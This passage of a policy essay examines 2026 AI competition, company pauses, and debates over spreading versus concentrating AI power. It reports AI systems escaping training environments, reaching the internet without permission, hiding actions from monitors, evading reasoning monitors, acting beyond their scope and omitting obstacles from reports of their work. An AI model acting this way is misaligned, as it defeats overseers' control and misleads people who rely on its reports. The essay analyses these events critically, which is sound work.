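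For the centralisation of power, countermeasures reduced the chance only from 18 to 11 percent. The experts apparently think that governments and companies can calm the race more easily than prevent the concentration of power. Saeri and colleagues warn that some risks may have fallen further because they started higher, but that can't explain this difference, since the centralisation of power started higher than the race and fell less.

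When all the experts picked their three greatest worries from the whole list, 23.5 percent chose the centralisation of power, making it the second most common choice. Competition was not in the top five, although it had scored high on severity, which experts rated only for risks in their own field.

The percentages are less alarming than they look, because a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. That is a twentieth of the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic's share sale was expected to approach. The experts also had to imagine the countermeasures themselves, so two who gave the same answer may have had quite different policies in mind.

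The survey is also not independent of the theory. Saeri and colleagues explain the race with the familiar argument that a developer that slows down bears the loss while everyone else shares the benefit. Experts who have read the models will tend to repeat the models' conclusions. Han, who co-wrote the race experiment, is one of the study's many authors, and a large number of them also served on the panel.

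Bengio and colleagues describe the conditions under which competition could do harm. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts are voluntary. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A developer under competitive pressure may therefore have to interpret ambiguous test results under rules that it wrote and can change.

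### The record for 2026

Both leading American companies made decisions that favoured speed and decisions that favoured caution, sometimes in the same month.

| 2026 | Toward speed | Toward caution |
|---|---|---|
| February and March | Anthropic narrows its promise to delay dangerous models; OpenAI agrees to supply models for classified military networks | Anthropic refuses to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance |
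| August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run after a delay | OpenAI stops part of its training for two weeks; Anthropic pauses higher-risk training |
| September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra and three other models | OpenAI stops training its most capable models and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October | OpenAI resumes training | |
| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI lets in outside assessors; Anthropic discloses that it delayed part of a model's training |

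### Anthropic's exception for a close race

The clearest written evidence of competitive pressure comes from Anthropic. Until February 2026, its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards did not depend on its rivals' progress. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the new commitment to delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

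Competition explains this change better than a safety finding, outside scrutiny or cost, because Anthropic made the exception depend on its rivals' progress. The exception fits the company's warning that if a careful developer slows down alone, the least cautious developers may catch up. But it applies when the leaders are close together, which is when developers are least cautious in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic would also decide for itself whether its lead was significant.

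A policy change is only a change in what a company permits itself to do. To show that competition had made Anthropic less safe, one would need a case in which it went ahead with a model that its old promise would have stopped, and no such case is publicly known.

Anthropic's dispute with the US military shows more directly how a rival can undo one company's restraint. Anthropic barred the military from using Claude for domestic surveillance or in autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then cut back its use of Claude and declared the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, though critics thought the agreement allowed a wide range of military uses.

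Anthropic also gained from its refusal, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days. The public can reward a company for a refusal that makes the news, but it is much less likely to notice an extra month of testing. And because the dispute was about how customers use AI, it is weak evidence about the pressure to develop AI quickly.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

Most of the restraint later in the year followed the security incident at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI responded by stopping reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks, but only on its latest models intended for release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August. Its largest planned run was still on hold then, and OpenAI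 restarted it ten days later.

A safety finding best explains this pause. Besides the incident, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own rules. OpenAI said it intended to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" with the largest run, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

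Outside scrutiny probably contributed, because the victim was another company and the whole industry knew what had happened. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes increased scrutiny of OpenAI and the other leading developers at the time. OpenAI was also judging its new model while rewriting the rules that define levels such as "Critical".

OpenAI wrote that the measures involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its president, Greg Brockman, later said it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August. If cost had been its main concern, OpenAI would have had good reason to do less.

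OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still began releasing Astra two days later, with added safeguards.

The next pause began on 20 September, after a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI urgently halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October.

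During an 11-day pause in frontier model training over security concerns, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents used unknown software flaws and configuration errors to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the weaknesses and cut off its training environments from the internet before resuming training.

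OpenAI's pause held up work on future models, but the company kept competing for customers. It lists GPT-6 Sol and Luna as released on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, and both dates fell during the pause. It advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price.

The safety finding explains the September pause even better than the August one, because OpenAI stopped as soon as its own model got out. The September pause may have lasted only 11 days because OpenAI feared losing ground, or the repairs may have needed no more time than that. Outsiders couldn't easily judge which, because OpenAI didn't disclose the restart until 23 October.

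The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

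The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. In Gan's calibrated model of the race, losing a month lowers a developer's one-in-three chance of winning by less than two percentage points. OpenAI's conduct therefore shows that a leading developer will stop briefly after an obvious security failure, but it is poor evidence about whether the same developer would stop for six months over a danger it suspected but hadn't yet seen.

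### The model OpenAI held back

In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its best model that it had planned to release in October. It said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

This was a commercial problem as well as a safety finding. A business that asks an AI agent to tidy up its accounts doesn't want it to change the payroll too. A developer has selfish reasons to withhold a model like that, even if it isn't worried about catastrophes. The decision to withhold it is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the developer would sacrifice profit for safety.

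The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's initial public offering, and that OpenAI claimed Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. The timing may have been a coincidence, but shelving the earlier update had delayed OpenAI's flagship by less than two months.

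It is unclear how much safer the replacement was. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety document released with a new model. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

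OpenAI reported this openly and said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. GPT-6.2 Astra was its first released model to reach the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement. thezvi argues that similar scores to GPT-6 Astra's mean OpenAI is losing ground, because a more capable model needs to be better aligned and is harder to test. If he is right, OpenAI held back one model for poor behaviour and then released a more capable one that was no better aligned than the model already on sale. But the published comparison doesn't include the model OpenAI held back, so the new model may still be a clear improvement on that one.

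### Whether restraint spread

Anthropic also slowed some of its own work. At the end of August, it announced it had halted outside evaluations of hacking ability and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In November, a spokesperson said that, to allow for more security, the company had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of data. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) adds that Anthropic temporarily suspended some tests in which models had internet access.

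The two pauses probably had a shared cause. Test versions of both companies' models had reached outside systems without permission, which gave each company reason to pause regardless of what the other did. One company could instead have copied the other's caution, the reverse of what happened in the laboratory, but neither has said that it paused because its rival had. Anthropic did show that it would hold back some work in a close race, despite the exception it wrote into its policy in February.

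Outside scrutiny grew during the autumn. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to adequately contain experimental AI systems. OpenAI disputes the allegation. The same day, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI had promised in September to admit outside evaluators, so the lawsuit can't explain that decision.

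OpenAI was less welcoming when governments wanted to make such checks compulsory. In September, Axios quoted the New York legislator Alex Bores, who pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. This fits badly with the theory that competitors want a rule that would bind them all. OpenAI might answer that state laws would not bind its foreign rivals, or that a national rule would be better. Another possible explanation is that it prefers checks it is free to end.

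OpenAI gave safety as its reason for not selling shares to the public in 2026. It was also raising private funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so the decision was a smaller financial sacrifice than it would have been without that money. Anthropic went ahead with its listing on 19 November.

Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that restraint will last. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some thought the problems could be fixed. Others thought the companies should stop training new models altogether, and some feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

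Nearly all of these people are anonymous, and their fears about what executives will do are not evidence that executives have done it. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", which commits it to very little. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry-wide limit on the most powerful systems until developers had reliable ways to control them. The next day, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users a version of GPT-6.2 Sol. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt to releases or training.

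Some insiders would rather keep the strongest models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit from them only through specialised products. This would prevent customers from misusing the models, but Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were unreleased.

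## The argument that wide distribution prevents concentration

Unlike the insiders who would keep the strongest models inside the companies, the heads of OpenAI and Meta publicly call for putting powerful AI in as many hands as possible, so that nobody can use it to dominate everyone else. Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Self-improving AI gives great power to whoever controls it.
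2. If one party alone controls it, nobody else can check that party.
3. If many parties control it, they check one another.
4. Developers should therefore spread it widely, and do so early.

The first two premises restate the fear that a small lead could become lasting power, which is plausible but unproven. The danger of one party holding advanced AI doesn't show that many parties would check one another. Three companies with equally good AI could fix prices together, or one holder among a thousand could own nearly all the chips. Distribution would have to come early because a party that is already far ahead has little reason to share, and nobody can force it to. The conclusion also assumes that spreading AI would do less harm, through misuse or instability, than concentrating it.

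### From open research to personal superintelligence

OpenAI began with this argument. Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, quotes an account of a dinner at which the founders discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They concluded that many would be safer because the systems would keep each other in check. In December 2015, OpenAI announced itself as a non-profit that would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015).

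The announcement on OpenAI's website now says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The original press release used the more cautious phrase "as is possible safely", which appears in both Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The qualification seems to have disappeared within a week, since the blogger Scott Alexander quoted the shorter version on 17 December.

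In *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander (2015) reproduces an interview in which the journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether they would be empowering "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor. He said a single, vastly more powerful AI would be worse, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or a bad actor got control of it. He also promised that "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone."

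Alexander doubted that anyone needed this protection. He argued that if AI improves slowly, a government can break up a company that grows too powerful, as the US government once threatened to do with Microsoft. If AI improves so fast that its owner could defeat the US military before anyone reacted, giving everybody the research also gives it to people who would use it to do harm. This is a good objection to the founders' version, but it assumes that the government is the remedy. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post in his own name on OpenAI's website, Ball (2026) worries that the state itself could use AI to stop needing its citizens' cooperation.

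Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that open-source AI would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), though he left some room to keep future models closed. His August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, puts more emphasis on "personal superintelligence", meaning an AI agent for every person, with free versions for billions of people. Meta would still release "some" open models, but most people would use the agent as a service that Meta runs.

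Altman's idea of distribution has changed in a similar way. In New Delhi in February 2026, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he called the democratisation of AI "the only fair and safe path forward" and said that centralising it in one company or country could lead to ruin. He argued that some things will go wrong if control is shared, but that sharing it avoids one enormous failure, permanent totalitarian rule. He also estimated that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. If he is right, who owns the data centres matters more than almost anything else he discussed. He mentioned "extremely unbalanced compute" only as a problem that superintelligence might help people to solve.

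In *Our principles* (April 2026), Altman reduces the choice to two futures, one in which a "small handful of companies" controls superintelligence and one in which people hold power in a decentralised way. OpenAI's goal is to get general AI to as many people as possible. Altman recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about publishing the weights of GPT-2, a worry he now considers misplaced. He takes this as a reason to release products in stages so that society can adapt, which falls well short of making everything available to everyone.

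Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, argues in *All Watched Over* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory, that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, not even a well-behaved AI. He speaks only for himself. He thinks the United States has done well because of its checks and balances rather than the virtue of its presidents. But he admits that the technology currently favours concentration. Hobbyists in the 1970s could hope for small, cheap computers, whereas AI keeps improving by using more computing power in ever larger data centres. He fears that concentration may be the default, and that developing AI by centralised means may not lead to a decentralised future.

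In *Two AI futures*, the writer Ramez Naam contrasts a "Singleton" world, which relies on one perfectly designed AI, with a "Plural" world, where nearly everyone has access to many models. He admits the plural world would have accidents and malicious use, but he thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who would give it up. He argues that fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments, while concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century.

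The history is real, but it may not apply to AI. In the plural societies Naam admires, rulers depended on their citizens' cooperation, and AI may remove that dependence. That possibility makes concentrated power more frightening, but it also makes past societies weaker evidence that many holders of AI would keep each other in check. A reader of Naam's essay raised a different objection, comparing a diversity of AI models to a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

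### How the checks are supposed to work

Supporters of wide distribution say it prevents concentrated power in four ways: rivals balance one another, defenders get the same tools as attackers, users can leave, and many values shape the future. Each depends on conditions that wide access alone doesn't provide.

Zuckerberg uses lawyers to illustrate how rivals could balance each other. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even with a bad case, but if everybody had one, the better case would win more often than it does today. He imagines a similar balance between people's agents, and between several frontier developers whose models have different values. The example works well partly because a judge applies the same rules to both sides and a wealthy litigant can't get a thousand times as long to speak. Where no such institution exists, rivals can balance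 each other only if they have comparable strength and opposing interests. Ball adds that America's founders wanted powers strong enough to restrain each other, not the greatest possible decentralisation. He compares these powers to the bodies of a solar system, in which moons orbit planets and planets orbit a sun.

The case for giving defenders the same tools as attackers is clearest in computer security. Zuckerberg writes that one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had one, people would find and repair the weaknesses first. The attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence for this, because its staff relied on widely available open models to fix the flaws. Alex Goller, an engineer at the security company Illumio, said in ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* that the responders had been unable to use frontier models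 during the incident. A defender may therefore badly need a tool that no company can refuse to provide. However, this was only one incident, and an attacker could have downloaded the same models.

Customers can also restrain a provider by leaving it, if they have an alternative. Alex Komoroske, who runs the software company Common Tools, explains in Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future* how they could lose this freedom. An assistant becomes more useful as it gathers information about its user, and if the provider keeps that information, a user who switches has to start over. He wants people to own this information and carry it between services, and he thinks an export button isn't enough.

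A business that moves to an open model four months behind the leader also gives up far more capability when progress is fast. This would put it at a serious disadvantage if its competitors stayed with the leader, so the threat to leave would be weakest during rapid self-improvement.

### How many people should hold power

Zuckerberg also wants many people to direct AI because people disagree about what makes a good life. A single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone.

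Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* reaches a partly similar conclusion from a very different starting point. It assumes that there is a correct moral view, and estimates how many powerholders it would take for the future to turn out nearly as good as possible by that view. The estimate is roughly 10,000 to 1 million, assuming that powerholders differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do.

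One of the models behind the estimate has three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to use as much of the universe as possible for the right purpose, "rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, and "easygoers" care little about distant galaxies. Bodhisattvas and rivals divide the resources between them, and the value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, a group of 100 powerholders probably includes neither, and the expected value is only about 1 percent of the maximum. It rises to 9 percent with 1,000 powerholders and 43 percent with 10,000. It never goes above 50 percent, because rivals get half on average.

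Other considerations give similar ranges. Powerholders who argue with equals may reflect better on their own values, but most of that benefit comes from having tens or hundreds of them instead of one. A larger group can also jointly pay for things that each member values only a little, and this benefit grows until the group reaches about a million people. But a larger group is also more likely to include someone who wants to destroy everything. If one person in a million were like that, a group of a million would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. The author thinks it somewhat unlikely that one person could do so much damage alone.

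These figures rest on guesses, as the author says repeatedly. The estimated frequency of bodhisattvas alone ranges from one person in four to one in a million. The calculation leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power, the illegitimate ways people seize it, and the kind of person who tends to succeed. Because of such omissions, the author's overall best guess is higher than the range the models give. People who take power together are usually alike, so 10,000 employees of one company would be much less diverse than 10,000 strangers.

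Even so, most of the benefit in these models comes from avoiding rule by a handful of people, and little comes from going beyond a million powerholders, or about one in 8,000 people alive. Someone who wants power for all eight billion needs another reason, such as fairness. Giving a billion people access to a chatbot doesn't make them powerholders in this sense, because powerholders in these models control resources and a user may control only an account.

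### Five things that can spread

Access, weights, compute, income and decision rights each protect against different dangers when widely distributed. The table compares them with four ways AI could concentrate power.

| What spreads | Stops a provider from cutting people off? | Stops one party from outgrowing the rest? | Stops a small group from seizing a state? | Protects people whose work loses its value? |
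|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | No | Slightly | Slightly | No |
| Weights | Yes, for published models | Partly | Partly | No |
| Compute | Partly | Yes, if better software spreads too | Partly | Only if it earns them an income |
| Income | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Decision rights | Yes, if enforceable | Yes, if enforceable | Partly | Partly |

Access to AI makes people more productive and might help journalists or officials uncover a plot, but the provider can withdraw it. Nobody can take back published weights, and outsiders can examine them for a hidden loyalty to the developer, although they might not find it. This protection covers only the models a developer publishes. For example, Meta trained its open Glimmer models by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. Fortune (2026) reports that the larger model, Muse Spark, was proprietary.

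People with their own compute can run an open model without permission, but their chips are of little use if they can't get a good model. Meta plans to sell additional compute through an auction that charges the lowest possible price and directs capacity to its most valued uses. Bidders can only offer what they can afford, so compute would tend to go to those who already have money.

A share of AI's income could replace lost wages, but it would not replace the power to strike, and whoever pays it could stop. Altman accepts part of this. He told his audience in New Delhi that tools and wealth are not enough and that people also need "agency and power".

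Decision rights address the problem most directly but are the hardest to spread. Ball borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" to warn that people could keep voting after they had lost any real influence. Companies can share some decisions without waiting for new laws. Zuckerberg says Meta will let its independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check each release against them. That would shift some power from Zuckerberg, who controls the company, to a few directors, but none to Meta's users.

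None of the five is sure to stop AI systems from taking power for themselves. Platformer criticises Zuckerberg for treating safety as a question of who has the power instead of whether people can control the systems at all. Zuckerberg does discuss control, and proposes that many agents with different goals should watch one another. He also argues that once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved the problem of aligning AI with individuals. That does not follow, because people might trust an agent that does what they want every day and never see how it behaves when it could escape their control.

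### The same model on 100,000 chips and on 100

Suppose two parties run the same open-weight model, one on 100,000 chips and the other on 100. If each chip does the work of ten people, the first party has the equivalent of a million workers and the second has the equivalent of a thousand, even though both have the same weights.

A thousandfold gap in compute may not matter for a job that a thousand workers can finish, such as checking a company's accounts, but it matters a great deal in AI research. In the growth equation that economists use for self-improvement, two parties with the same software improve it at speeds proportional to their compute raised to the power k, the return to research effort. Even if workers duplicate each other so much that k is only 0.5, the larger party goes about 32 times as fast. The smaller party would need more than two and a half years to make the progress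 its rival makes in a month. The larger party doesn't have to publish what it finds, so the two may have equally good software only on the day they download the model.

If a thousand small parties pooled their chips, they would have as many as the large party. But they would also have to agree on how to use them, which the large party doesn't need to do.

Zuckerberg has used the same inequality to argue that open weights are safe. In 2024, according to Time, he wrote that if everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more compute can check bad actors with less. But preventing concentration requires that weaker parties can check the strongest one. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute replied in Time that not every large actor is benevolent, and that authoritarian states might use such models to stay in power. Zuckerberg could answer that the public as a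 whole is larger than any criminal or company. That would help only if the public controlled a good deal of compute.

He takes the problem seriously when he turns to self-improvement. An AI system that works on its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt, he writes, and could then outweigh everyone else combined. With a hundredfold advantage, any share above 1/101 of the world's compute, or just under 1 percent, would be enough. Even dividing compute evenly among fifty companies wouldn't prevent this, because each would have 2 percent.

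Zuckerberg suggests two safeguards. Several developers could reach self-improvement at about the same time, or companies could devote most of their AI's intelligence to people's own goals. Suppose companies gave the public 80 percent of all compute and kept 20 percent for self-improvement. If the hundredfold gain stayed with the self-improving systems, those systems would have 25 times the public's effective compute. Giving the public most of the compute therefore protects people only if they also get the software improvements quickly.

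He also writes that any developer whose AI doesn't put substantial compute into improving itself will fall behind, and that even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable. So the most prominent defender of distribution expects his own company to join the race to build self-improving AI, and his plan depends on several companies getting there at nearly the same time.

### Selling access while keeping the rest

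Critics accuse companies like OpenAI of concentrating power while promising to distribute it. Komoroske, for example, argues that OpenAI wants ChatGPT to become the main way people experience AI, and that a company that knows everything about its users and needs to keep them engaged will be tempted to steer them. He doesn't accuse its staff of bad intentions. He also concedes that the cost of building models may make some centralisation unavoidable, so his main demand is to separate the model from people's personal information.

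The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that Altman offers people access but doesn't present competing providers as an alternative, which lets OpenAI remain at the centre while speaking of decentralisation. According to Shimabukuro's AI-assisted commentary (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes the same complaint about Meta. Goertzel writes that a balance among the users of a system is not a balance of power over the system, and he calls Meta's offer "home ownership in a company town".

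Part of OpenAI's reply is that AI can't be cheap enough for everyone until somebody builds the infrastructure, though Altman concedes that buying so much compute on relatively small revenue looks weird. He also wants key decisions to go through democratic processes, not just companies, and says governments may need new economic models to share the wealth. OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers before it proceeds.

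The point about cost is sound, since few people could use frontier AI if it stayed as scarce as it is now. But cheap access still leaves OpenAI in charge of the model, the data centres and the terms of use. The promise of democratic decisions would answer the critics better if it were binding, but Altman doesn't say which decisions OpenAI would give up, or to whom. The Decoder points out that AI companies are meanwhile putting millions into political lobbying.

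The argument's first premise is about AI that can improve itself, but OpenAI plans to give everyone a personal assistant while it builds an automated researcher to speed up its own work. A billion people could have excellent assistants and still be unable to check what the researcher is doing. Wide distribution would limit a company's power only if it included the capability that makes the company powerful, or gave outsiders some say over how the company uses that capability.

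Customers also have access only to released models. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for six months before selling it. If capability doubles every six months, customers' models are half as capable as the company's. If research speeds up until capability doubles every month, they are one sixty-fourth as capable, even though the delay is still six months. Zuckerberg says the most dangerous scenario from the standpoint of balance is one in which leading developers train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons.

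This makes some forms of caution awkward for supporters of distribution. A company that delays a release for more testing but keeps using the model for its own research may protect the public from misuse while increasing its own advantage. If it also stops using the model, the delay doesn't increase that advantage. When OpenAI suspected in August that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability, it paused any internal work on the model where its new controls couldn't be met, according to ITPro, so the restriction applied to the company as well as its customers.

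### Who gets Astra's hacking skills

Astra's release was a good test of the argument because OpenAI had to decide whether to distribute an ability that could do great damage. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on 1 September that OpenAI would release the model soon but give its most advanced cybersecurity features only to a small group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and companies in a programme for trusted customers, but OpenAI declined to name the companies.

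OpenAI had already divided Daybreak, its security programme, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives a wider group of organisations general frontier models for tasks such as analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red offers models that are specially trained to find flaws and test whether an attacker could exploit them, and that refuse fewer risky requests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. OpenAI planned to start with the testers for Astra and then expand defensive access through Daybreak Blue. In *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November, OpenAI introduced a more specialised model, also through Daybreak, and promised to expand access to trusted defenders.

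OpenAI said it aimed to "put frontier intelligence in the hands of trusted defenders everywhere" before attackers could use such abilities on a large scale. It committed $1 billion to subsidise six months of Daybreak access and invited applications from local governments, community banks, non-profits and volunteers who maintain open-source software. These groups could least afford to protect themselves. Fortune describes defensive security as a critical source of revenue for OpenAI, so the company also had a commercial motive.

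This distribution is limited. The public got Astra without its most dangerous skills, a chosen group got more of its abilities, and nobody outside OpenAI got the weights or any formal say in who counts as trusted. Limited distribution still helps defenders, perhaps more than giving everyone the same tool would, because they can repair their systems before most attackers have anything comparable. But it weakens the balance between rivals, because a government that already had more hackers than any citizen received an advantage that citizens did not. Neither citizens nor the excluded companies could find out who else had it.

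Altman had allowed for such a decision in April, when he wrote that there might be periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Ball says that the balance of power is wrong in a world where any malicious individual could easily harm millions. Both positions are reasonable, but they let the company restrict access to any ability it considers too dangerous to share. Those abilities will often be the ones that give the most power to whoever keeps them.

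Zuckerberg would not withhold such abilities for long, but he too wants governments to have them first. He proposes that developers share unfinished versions of new models with the US government, and he accepts that it might have an advantage for a time in using the most advanced systems. He and OpenAI therefore disagree mostly about how long a select few should stay ahead of everyone else.

Competitors may settle that question before OpenAI does. If open-weight models also trailed closed ones by four months in hacking, anyone with enough hardware would have something like Astra's abilities by early January 2027, whether or not OpenAI trusted them. The gap in hacking could be longer, because the four-month estimate comes from general tests of capability and developers of open models might hold back dangerous skills.

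## Dangers of spreading the technology itself

Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware can use it without anyone's permission. This appeals to people who fear a dominant company, but critics of distribution have four main objections. Somebody may use the technology to kill on a huge scale. A balance between rivals that keep improving their AI may not last. The systems may not obey any of the people who hold them. Even obedient systems, competing with one another, may push people out of decisions.

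### One holder in a million

Suppose n people hold a powerful AI, and each has a small chance p of using it to attempt mass harm. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one attempt is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at one in a million, this gives:

| Holders | Chance of at least one attempt | Expected number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
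| 10 million | 99.995% | 10 |
| 1 billion | practically 100% | 1,000 |

If one person in a million would misuse the technology, a laboratory with a thousand vetted staff can reasonably hope to employ no such person, but a company with a billion users should expect to have about a thousand of them.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear fission could have been one. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If it had required only glass, a metal object and a battery, any science student could eventually have worked out how to make one. Some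 might have belonged to what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. To stop them, governments would have had to confiscate even ordinary materials such as window glass.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from carrying out illegal acts, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means that at least 15 percent of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that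 it's false.

Bostrom argues that the world could protect itself from a black-ball technology with far stronger preventive policing and global governance. Spreading such a technology could therefore make people demand the concentrated power that distribution was supposed to prevent. A commenter on the forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that Bostrom's claim is conditional, though some readers take him to be calling for mass surveillance. Surveillance would be necessary if, for example, one malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions, so the case for it depends on how probable the hypothesis is.

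The best reply to the misuse objection is that most attempts fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, then p·q replaces p in the formula. With a billion holders, about a thousand people try. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent if q is one in a thousand, but 1 percent if q is one in 100,000. Supporters of distribution expect q to stay low because everyone else's technology improves too. Other people's AI can help design a vaccine against a virus made in a basement, and the largest weapons need facilities that a government can find.

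Defence works better for software than for disease. A developer can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine takes time to make and the virus spreads in the meantime. Defence also has to hold in every field, while an attacker can choose the field where it is weakest. It has also done little to protect the world from nuclear weapons. Bostrom notes that only nine states have them and that no other group is believed to have ever had one, which he credits partly to treaties and nonproliferation efforts. Those efforts could work because the materials are scarce. Whether similar efforts could limit biological weapons depends largely on what is scarce in making them and whether AI can supply it.

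### What novices managed in a laboratory

The best public evidence on this comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a working laboratory. The participants worked alone, without instructions, on five tasks that model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the participants, 76 had the internet with AI blocked, and 77 also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests.

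Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks, a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The gap was clearest for growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, though this fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

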